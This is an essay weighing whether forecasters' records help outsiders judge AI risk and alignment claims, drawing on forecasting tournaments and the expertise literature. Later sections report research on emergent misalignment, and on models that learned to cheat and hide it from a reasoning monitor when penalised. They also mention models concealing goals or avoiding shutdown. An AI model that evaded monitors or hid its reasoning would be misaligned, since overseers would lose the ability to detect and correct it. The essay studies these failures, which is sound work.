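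The reasoning problems are more relevant to the third premise because they aren't about current events. People's sensitivity to base rates and skill at Bayesian reasoning predicted their forecasting accuracy even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. So skill with probabilities seems to help with many kinds of forecast. But the test doesn't capture everything that makes a superforecaster, since a third of the superforecasters who took it scored below the 75th percentile.

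### Superforecasters in the laboratory

In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers and colleagues asked whether people who forecast well also reason well about artificial problems. Their first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 ordinary forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and their second, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

The surveys measured consistency, discrimination and coherence. To test the first two, the researchers asked people what probabilities they took phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" to mean in statements about various events. Consistent people should give a phrase a fairly narrow range of probabilities and much the same meaning whatever the event. People who discriminate well should assign very different probabilities to "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Coherence means following the rules of probability. One problem involved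 two jars of cookies, with three quarters of the cookies plain in the first jar and half in the second. If Fred picks a jar at random and takes out a plain cookie, the chance that it came from the first jar is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%.

| Problem | Superforecasters correct | Ordinary forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the facts that would identify an attacker | 41% | 36% | 32% |
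| Choosing the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declining a medical test that couldn't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Chance that an engine part is cracked after a positive test | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Chance of having HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every measure. They drew the sharpest distinctions between phrases and usually gave them the narrowest ranges, but the event affected their interpretations about as much as everyone else's. Their lead on the first problem in the table was not statistically significant.

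Mellers and colleagues combined each person's results into one score. The score's correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second, or 0.73 and over 0.8 after correcting for measurement error. The researchers suggested that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

The corrected figures probably exaggerate this. About half the people in the first survey were superforecasters, compared with only 2% of forecasters overall. Comparing an extreme group with everyone else makes a relationship look stronger than it is among ordinary people. The three qualities correlated with one another at only 0.20 on average. It is also debatable whether giving "likely" a narrow range is a sign of good judgment.

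The groups differed in other ways too. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20 and had none. Ordinary forecasters are a fairer comparison, but the ones in this study had worked alone and without training, while superforecasters had worked in teams. About half of the ordinary forecasters didn't reply to the surveys, and those who did may have been unusually keen on puzzles.

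Superforecasters who got a probability problem wrong were usually about as far off as other people who got it wrong. This suggests that superforecasters were more likely to know Bayes's rule, but that those who didn't know it guessed no better than others who didn't. Knowing the rule is useful on many subjects, but a person can learn it in an afternoon without becoming a good forecaster.

### Generalists and specialists

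Outsiders often have to choose between a generalist with an excellent record and a specialist who has spent years on the subject. In the most famous result favouring generalists, superforecasters were roughly 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts on the same questions, even though the analysts could see classified information.

This result is harder to interpret because the analysts made their forecasts by trading in a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. AI Impacts reports Tetlock as saying that the Good Judgment Project beat this market by 25% or 30%, and that superforecasters beat the project's own prediction market by about the same margin. If both figures are right, a market of analysts was about as accurate as a market of volunteers, so part of the superforecasters' advantage may have come from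 working in teams and from the way the project combined their forecasts. The comparison doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst if both worked alone, but it suggests that professional expertise and secret information gave the analysts surprisingly little advantage.

Other comparisons also find that specialists have little or no lead. Atanasov and Himmelstein's review covers several:

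- In Tetlock's study, experts who considered their expertise more relevant to the questions were not significantly better calibrated, and experts whom journalists and officials consulted more often were more overconfident.
- Doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were slightly worse than independent observers at predicting whether the treatment would work, though the difference could have been chance.
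- In the Good Judgment Project, people's ratings of their own expertise had no correlation with their accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with domain experts. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people, including members of both groups, to forecast dangers from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

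A tie gives an outsider no reason to prefer a superforecaster to a specialist, though it reflects well on the generalists, who had to learn about subjects the specialists already knew. Subject knowledge also helps generalists. In the Good Judgment Project, political knowledge predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did, with correlations of 0.22 for both. Generalists could learn much of what they needed from newspapers, but this is harder when the relevant facts are in technical papers or inside companies.

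### What kinds of question these were

All this evidence comes from a narrow range of questions. In IARPA's contest, most were about events between a month and a year away. The organisers also looked for questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%, so forecasters rarely had to judge events that seemed almost impossible.

Good forecasters keep some advantage at longer range. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But in Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years, and he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that there are few public records of scored forecasts looking more than about a year ahead. If nobody does better than chance on a question,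 skill at easier questions won't predict who gets it right.

The questions also had clear answers. IARPA defined a "significant" outbreak of bird flu by numbers of infections and deaths, so forecasters didn't have to decide what the question meant, and they soon found out whether they were right. For most questions they could find similar past cases, such as earlier elections or missile tests. A superforecaster interviewed by AI Impacts thought that having such cases made a large difference in forecasting technology. He guessed that it is fairly easy to predict how fast the price of computer hardware or solar panels will keep falling, but very difficult to predict when a new technology will appear.

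## Do good forecasters judge AI and its risks better?

The most direct test of whether a forecasting record carries over to AI is to have people with excellent records forecast AI alongside people who study it, and then see who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some of the short-range questions now have answers, but the most important questions, about whether AI will kill much of humanity by 2100, are still open.

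The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. (Summaries sometimes swap the two totals. Rose Hadshar, who wrote one with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters, but her table shows 88 of them answering the questions about AI risk.)

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament therefore partly compared superforecasters with effective altruists. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

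Some people also refused to take part. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said three superforecasters had told him that the experts were just wrong about these dangers and that they themselves would rather do something else. The most worried experts may have stayed away too, because they preferred to spend the time reducing the dangers.

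### What each group expected

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 in four stages. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts on their own. In the second stage, they joined separate teams, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups in the same teams. In the fourth, each team could look at other teams' forecasts and revise again.

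The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. It also gave cash prizes to participants whose teammates voted their explanations the most useful. A bonus in 2100 wouldn't motivate anyone, so for long-range questions it rewarded people for correctly predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

These were the median estimates at the end, as Hadshar reports them.

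| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the gap wasn't due to experts exaggerating every danger. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, so some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

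The groups differed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent these catastrophes, both gave AI the largest share.

It is unclear how literally to take such small probabilities. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. When it showed them the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number that was left. Superforecasters and experts might give steadier answers, but nobody has run this test on them. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, so their record is little evidence that they can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% one.

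### How little they persuaded each other

Participants wrote more than 5 million words of explanation and argument. Over the four stages, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on even this change, because the experts may have been reacting to the news.

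Some of the arguments he followed made no progress. An expert would cite estimates from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Participants commenting on the announcement also blamed the format. One, on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users, often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten their own reasoning.

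Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less charitable explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

In the interview, Karger gave another possible explanation for that pattern. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate may agree with a sceptic about the next two years and disagree completely about the next fifty, because a steep curve and a flat line can look alike at the start. The lack of persuasion fits with myside bias, but it doesn't show which group was more biased.

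### The first answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

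However, individual participants did not beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

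Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. The next table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models on mathematics problems, general academic knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
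| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was close to Paul Christiano's in his bet with Yudkowsky and was about as inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.84. The superforecasters' forecast was worse, with a score of 0.95.

We can use Goldman's method to estimate how far these results should shift trust towards the experts. The four outcomes were far from independent, because they all depended on how fast AI models improved. If we treat them as a single event, to which the experts gave 24.6% and the other group 9.7%, the ratio is about 2.5 in the experts' favour. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally on AI progress should then place about 72% of their trust in the experts. If the outcomes had been independent, we would multiply the ratios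 for all four, which gives about 65 to 1.

Superforecasters also underestimated the resources that would go into AI. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, their forecasts were already wrong in 2023, both for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 and for how much computing a dollar would buy. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of computing per dollar was also wrong, but by less.

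The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. For example, the experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Their success on AI may therefore come as much from enthusiasm for their subject as from a better understanding of it.

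### Were the most accurate people more worried?

The institute also checked whether people who had done well on the short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result leaves open whether forecasting skill helps in judging long-term risk, because we don't know the right answers about 2100. Suppose the most reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, given what people knew in 2022, was 1%. Skilled forecasters might all have said something close to 1%, while less skilled ones ranged from 0.01% to 30%, with as many too low as too high. Skill would then make estimates much better, but its correlation with those estimates could still be zero.

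The result suggests that neither side has more of the measured skill, so an outsider who trusts only the participants with the best short-range scores will still not know whether to be more or less worried about AI.

Even this conclusion is tentative, because the institute could have missed a weak relationship. Chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction among 169 people, and one of about 0.36 among 30 AI experts. The accuracy scores were also noisy, since they covered at most 38 questions. If their reliability was 0.36, the lowest estimate from earlier tournaments, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as only 0.15.

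The participants were also unusually good forecasters, as the comparison with the public shows, and correlations shrink when a sample covers only part of the range of skill. University admission tests, for instance, predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants. If skill varied half as much among the participants as in the population, a correlation of 0.3 in the population would shrink to about 0.16. This matters less to a legislator, who usually has to choose between superforecasters and experts rather than between either group and the public.

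A bigger problem is that the overall score combines AI with other subjects. Expecting little change worked well on many of the 38 questions but badly on the AI benchmarks, so a person's total score is weak evidence of how well they understood AI. There were too few AI questions to measure that separately with any confidence.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some of them have very few forecasts. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median superforecaster put this at 1% and the median AI expert at 9%, but only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

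Other forecasters with excellent records are much more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a team that did well in Scott Alexander's contests two years running, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Samotsvety's members may know more about AI, and the questions differ, but the wording doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Anyone who wants to rely on good forecasters about AI therefore still has to choose among them.

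### Predicting other people's forecasts

In 2023, before any of these accuracy results, better forecasters seemed to be less worried. People who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
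| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

There is some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well also make better short-term forecasts of events. If this were also true of long-term forecasts, it would be a reason to believe the lower estimates.

But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may already know what each other think.

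Karger and colleagues also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. This error suggests that they may not have understood the other side very well, but a person can misjudge how many people share an opinion and still be right to hold it. The institute rewarded predictions of other people's opinions because it couldn't wait for the real outcomes. Some outcomes are now known, and the people who forecast them best turned out to be no less worried than the others.

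### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The tournament's discussions were loosely organised, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more structure. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

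The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4.

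Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, not far below the worried group's 40%.

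These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants gave such reasoning more weight, and started from the observation that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. The assumption of slow change usually works well in forecasting tournaments, which may be one reason superforecasters favour it. But their success in those tournaments is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds for AI than that it holds for typical tournament questions.

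The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

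### Forecasts since 2025

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will question experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI over three years. In the first results, published in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), superforecasters and experts mostly agreed. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

Since then, superforecasters have caught up. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round of questions, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, when the panel repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. The question's scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

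| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance by 2040, asked in summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year when AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks at which AI will succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

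Superforecasters changed their minds about twice as much as experts on the importance of AI, which put them about where the experts had been nine months earlier. Changing one's mind when the evidence changes is part of good forecasting. But because superforecasters have updated, their opinions from 2022 are an outdated guide to what good forecasters think about AI.

The forecasts in the last row got an early check while the survey was still open. When the survey opened, the best AI model could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. On May 8, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could handle tasks of three hours and six minutes. Most of the progress that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year had happened in under three weeks.

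Expecting faster progress also raises estimates of risk. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% instead of 0.225%, and experts put it at 6% instead of 2%. The superforecasters' low estimates therefore depended partly on an expectation of slow progress that now looks doubtful, but even assuming AGI by 2070, they were much less worried than the experts.

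In LEAP's ninth round, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

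Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. On one benchmark in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, they expected better results than models achieved, though this may have been chance. The report also found that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 made bolder forecasts about benchmarks than others did. If the two groups' forecasts do differ, benchmark results may eventually show which group judges the pace of AI better, though not whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

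### A forecast about mathematics

The panel's biggest surprise so far came in mathematics. In August and September 2025, it estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

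Some panelists kept their early estimates low because the rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. That delay can make a low estimate sensible even if mathematics moves faster than expected. But many also doubted that AI could do the work. One expert thought current AI could get new results with known techniques, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy.

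Others relied on the base rate. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year, or about 9% from the time of the survey to the end of 2027, which is almost exactly the median expert's estimate. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who looked for similar past cases tended to be more accurate. The past cases in this survey were all human efforts, and the panelists with higher estimates mostly ignored them or argued that AI had changed the situation. They pointed instead to AI's gold medals at the Olympiad and to the head of Google DeepMind's statement that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

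One surprising event doesn't prove that 10% was a bad estimate, but the surprise was in the same direction as those about AI benchmarks after 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's forecasts were mostly far more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders. The experts disagreed widely on this question. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. But the typical expert, superforecaster and member of the public gave similar answers, so a legislator would have learned little more by asking the people with the best forecasting records.

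## Are alignment questions the kind that general judgment helps with?

The fourth premise of the argument from an outside record is that the skill behind the record also helps answer questions about alignment. This may fail because some questions are so unpredictable that nobody's judgment is much better than anyone else's. It may also fail because others are predictable only to people who have practised on very similar questions, so a good forecaster of elections has no advantage. General judgment is most useful for questions between these extremes, where a careful outsider can find patterns.

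### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman expected to disagree about experts' intuitions when they began to work together. Klein had spent much of his career studying people with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while much of Kahneman's work showed that experts' intuitions are often wrong. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

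Expert judgment tends to be reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Researchers who interviewed them found that they were responding to real signs, including some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share would do well, its price would already reflect that.

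People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked it by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed researchers' opposite conclusions about experts to differences between tasks. Some researchers had mainly studied experts in unchanging subjects such as physics, while others had studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. He lists astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and livestock judges among the professions with real expertise. His list of poor performers includes stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges,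 college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists, because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein think that most professions are like this, and that people often don't know the limits of their skill. They therefore advise against using an expert's confidence as a guide.

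These conditions apply to intuition, but people can sometimes answer an unprecedented question by calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. They had no past cases to consult, but they could rely on well-tested nuclear physics. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of what goals a machine will acquire in training, so people who argue about this depend more on their intuitions about which analogies fit.

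### The four kinds of judgment

Alignment judgments differ greatly in how well they meet the two conditions.

| | Forecasts for the next few years | Whether a method works on current models | Behaviour of far more capable systems | What goals a system should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases to learn from | Some | Many | Only weaker systems | Many, but without agreed answers |
| Wait for feedback | Months to years | Often days | Until such systems exist | No decisive feedback |
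| Who can read the result | Almost anyone | Mostly researchers | Perhaps nobody, if a system hides its goals | Only people who already have good judgment |

Forecasts about the next few years most resemble what tournament forecasters already do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as domain experts overall, though they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. General judgment seems to help with such questions, but less when AI breaks with past trends.

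People who run experiments are well placed to judge claims about current safety methods. They may learn within days whether a method failed, and can repeat the test hundreds of times. Outsiders can't easily judge the experiments, but they can ask whether independent teams got the same result and whether the method still worked after a model's release. Nguyen calls a domain a "cognitive swamp" if its tests are so hard to interpret that it is almost a cognitive island. Research on current methods is probably a swamp for a legislator, but much less so for a software engineer.

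People making judgments about far more capable AI systems get little feedback before those systems exist. Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is impossible, and ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. An AI system may be more predictable than world history, since its developers choose how to train it and can run the same test on many copies. But they can practise only on weaker systems, and the feedback they get may be misleading. If a model behaved well only because it was hiding its goals, every test it passed would make its developers more confident in a method that didn't work.

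Some testable evidence still bears on these judgments. Someone who says that ordinary training tends to produce deceptive models should expect early signs of deception in current ones and would have to explain their absence, while a sceptic would have to explain any that appeared. Such evidence can shift an outsider's opinion a little, but both sides can reasonably say that a much more capable system would be different.

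Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some studies identify experts by their reputation among peers, while others require superior performance that they can reproduce. Almost no one can demonstrate such performance on questions about far more capable AI systems, so outsiders who rely on researchers' opinions of one another would be judging them almost entirely by reputation.

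Choosing a system's goals is the part of alignment most like a true cognitive island. A company can test whether its assistant follows a rule about risky requests, and a good forecaster may be able to predict how users will react to the rule, but neither the test nor the forecast would show whether the rule is right. Nguyen argues that moral experts can still help each other, but that people with bad values can't rely on experts to correct them, because such people tend to choose bad advisers.

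### A result that surprised researchers

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a language model to write code with undisclosed security flaws also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. They had discovered it by accident, after an earlier project on whether models could describe habits they had picked up in training.

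Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The list included the real results, but the researchers didn't know which they were. According to Evans's posts, collected in *on emergent misalignment*, they found the real results highly surprising. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* adds that the survey was pre-registered, meaning the team had recorded its plan in advance.

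The survey was done before the results were public, which helps because many people later said they had expected them. Even Yudkowsky said "I wouldn't have called this outcome". At least one commentator had predicted, more vaguely, that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

The survey is only one test, and Betley and colleagues might not have run it if the result hadn't surprised them too. Ratings of surprise also can't be turned into Brier scores. The team didn't report how superforecasters or machine learning researchers outside AI safety would have answered, so we can't tell whether good general judgment would have helped. But the survey suggests that working on AI safety hadn't given people a reliable intuition for this new kind of result.

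It also didn't settle what to expect from more advanced systems. Yudkowsky thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities were tangled together, which might keep AI systems useful for longer before they became dangerous. But he didn't expect this to last in much more capable systems, and it didn't change his view of the eventual outcome.

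Later research suggests that emergent misalignment follows patterns people could learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal representations to measure how similar questions were to the harmful training data. After training, the model gave more harmful answers to the more similar questions. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. That figure probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation from the part of each network where it was strongest.

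### Can a good general forecaster find the pattern?

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the fourth premise directly, but with AI models as the forecasters. Chen and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular data would make it noticeably worse in some way, such as by leading it to flatter or deceive users. They cite earlier work in which language models matched or beat people at ordinary forecasting, so leading models are a reasonable stand-in for skilled generalists.

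The leading models forecast badly. Chen and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The best leading model scored 65%, and some did no better than chance. Models that forecast how training would affect them did worse than chance.

A more specialised system achieved 80%. One model examined the training data and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined those ratings with how often each problem had appeared in past experiments and how the model being trained had behaved beforehand. The system's Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.172 for always predicting 22%, which is roughly how often the problem appeared in the test cases.

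This fits Kahneman and Klein's account. The environment had patterns, but the general forecasters had no practice with them, while the formula had been fitted to hundreds of past results. Kahneman and Klein also note that formulas tend to predict better than people when cues are weak, because a formula uses the cues consistently. People may differ from language models, and the test used multiple-choice questions, which are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in conversation. Still, the study suggests that experience with similar experiments is more useful here than general forecasting skill.

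Such experiments give fast feedback, but even experienced researchers can misread it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers later found that this was largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. Once they removed that difference, models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can misbehave in very different ways, so a single score may not show what went wrong.

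### A warning about hidden shortcuts

Some safety researchers have made predictions that held up well. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can have a second model check that text for signs of cheating. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI warned that the obvious next step, penalising a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, could backfire. The critical post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* recounts that when they rewarded a model for cheating but punished it for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

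Google later did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less.

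A developer who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working and, like the physician with unwashed hands, grown more confident in a mistake.

The OpenAI researchers gave no probability, and Google's case was one small run that wasn't part of any released model. But the warning was correct, and the penalty did not reduce cheating. The warning came from a similar experiment on another model, which makes this an example of near transfer. An outsider deciding whom to trust about monitoring could have learned more from that experiment than from anyone's record on elections or epidemics.

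### Are probabilities of extinction good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates like those from the 2022 tournament. If they are right, the fourth premise fails for existential risk, the question that worries many people most, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting it.

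Narayanan and Kapoor consider several ways to estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can work out the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a species like ours. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think stating such a judgment as a number makes it seem much better founded than it is. They also think a democratic government needs stronger grounds than this before it restricts people's freedom.

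A forecaster's record would help if we could measure skill on rare events, but that takes an enormous number of them. In the tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Suppose the two groups gave these same probabilities to many separate dangers. Each time a danger failed to materialise, Goldman's ratio would favour the superforecasters by only

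(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03.

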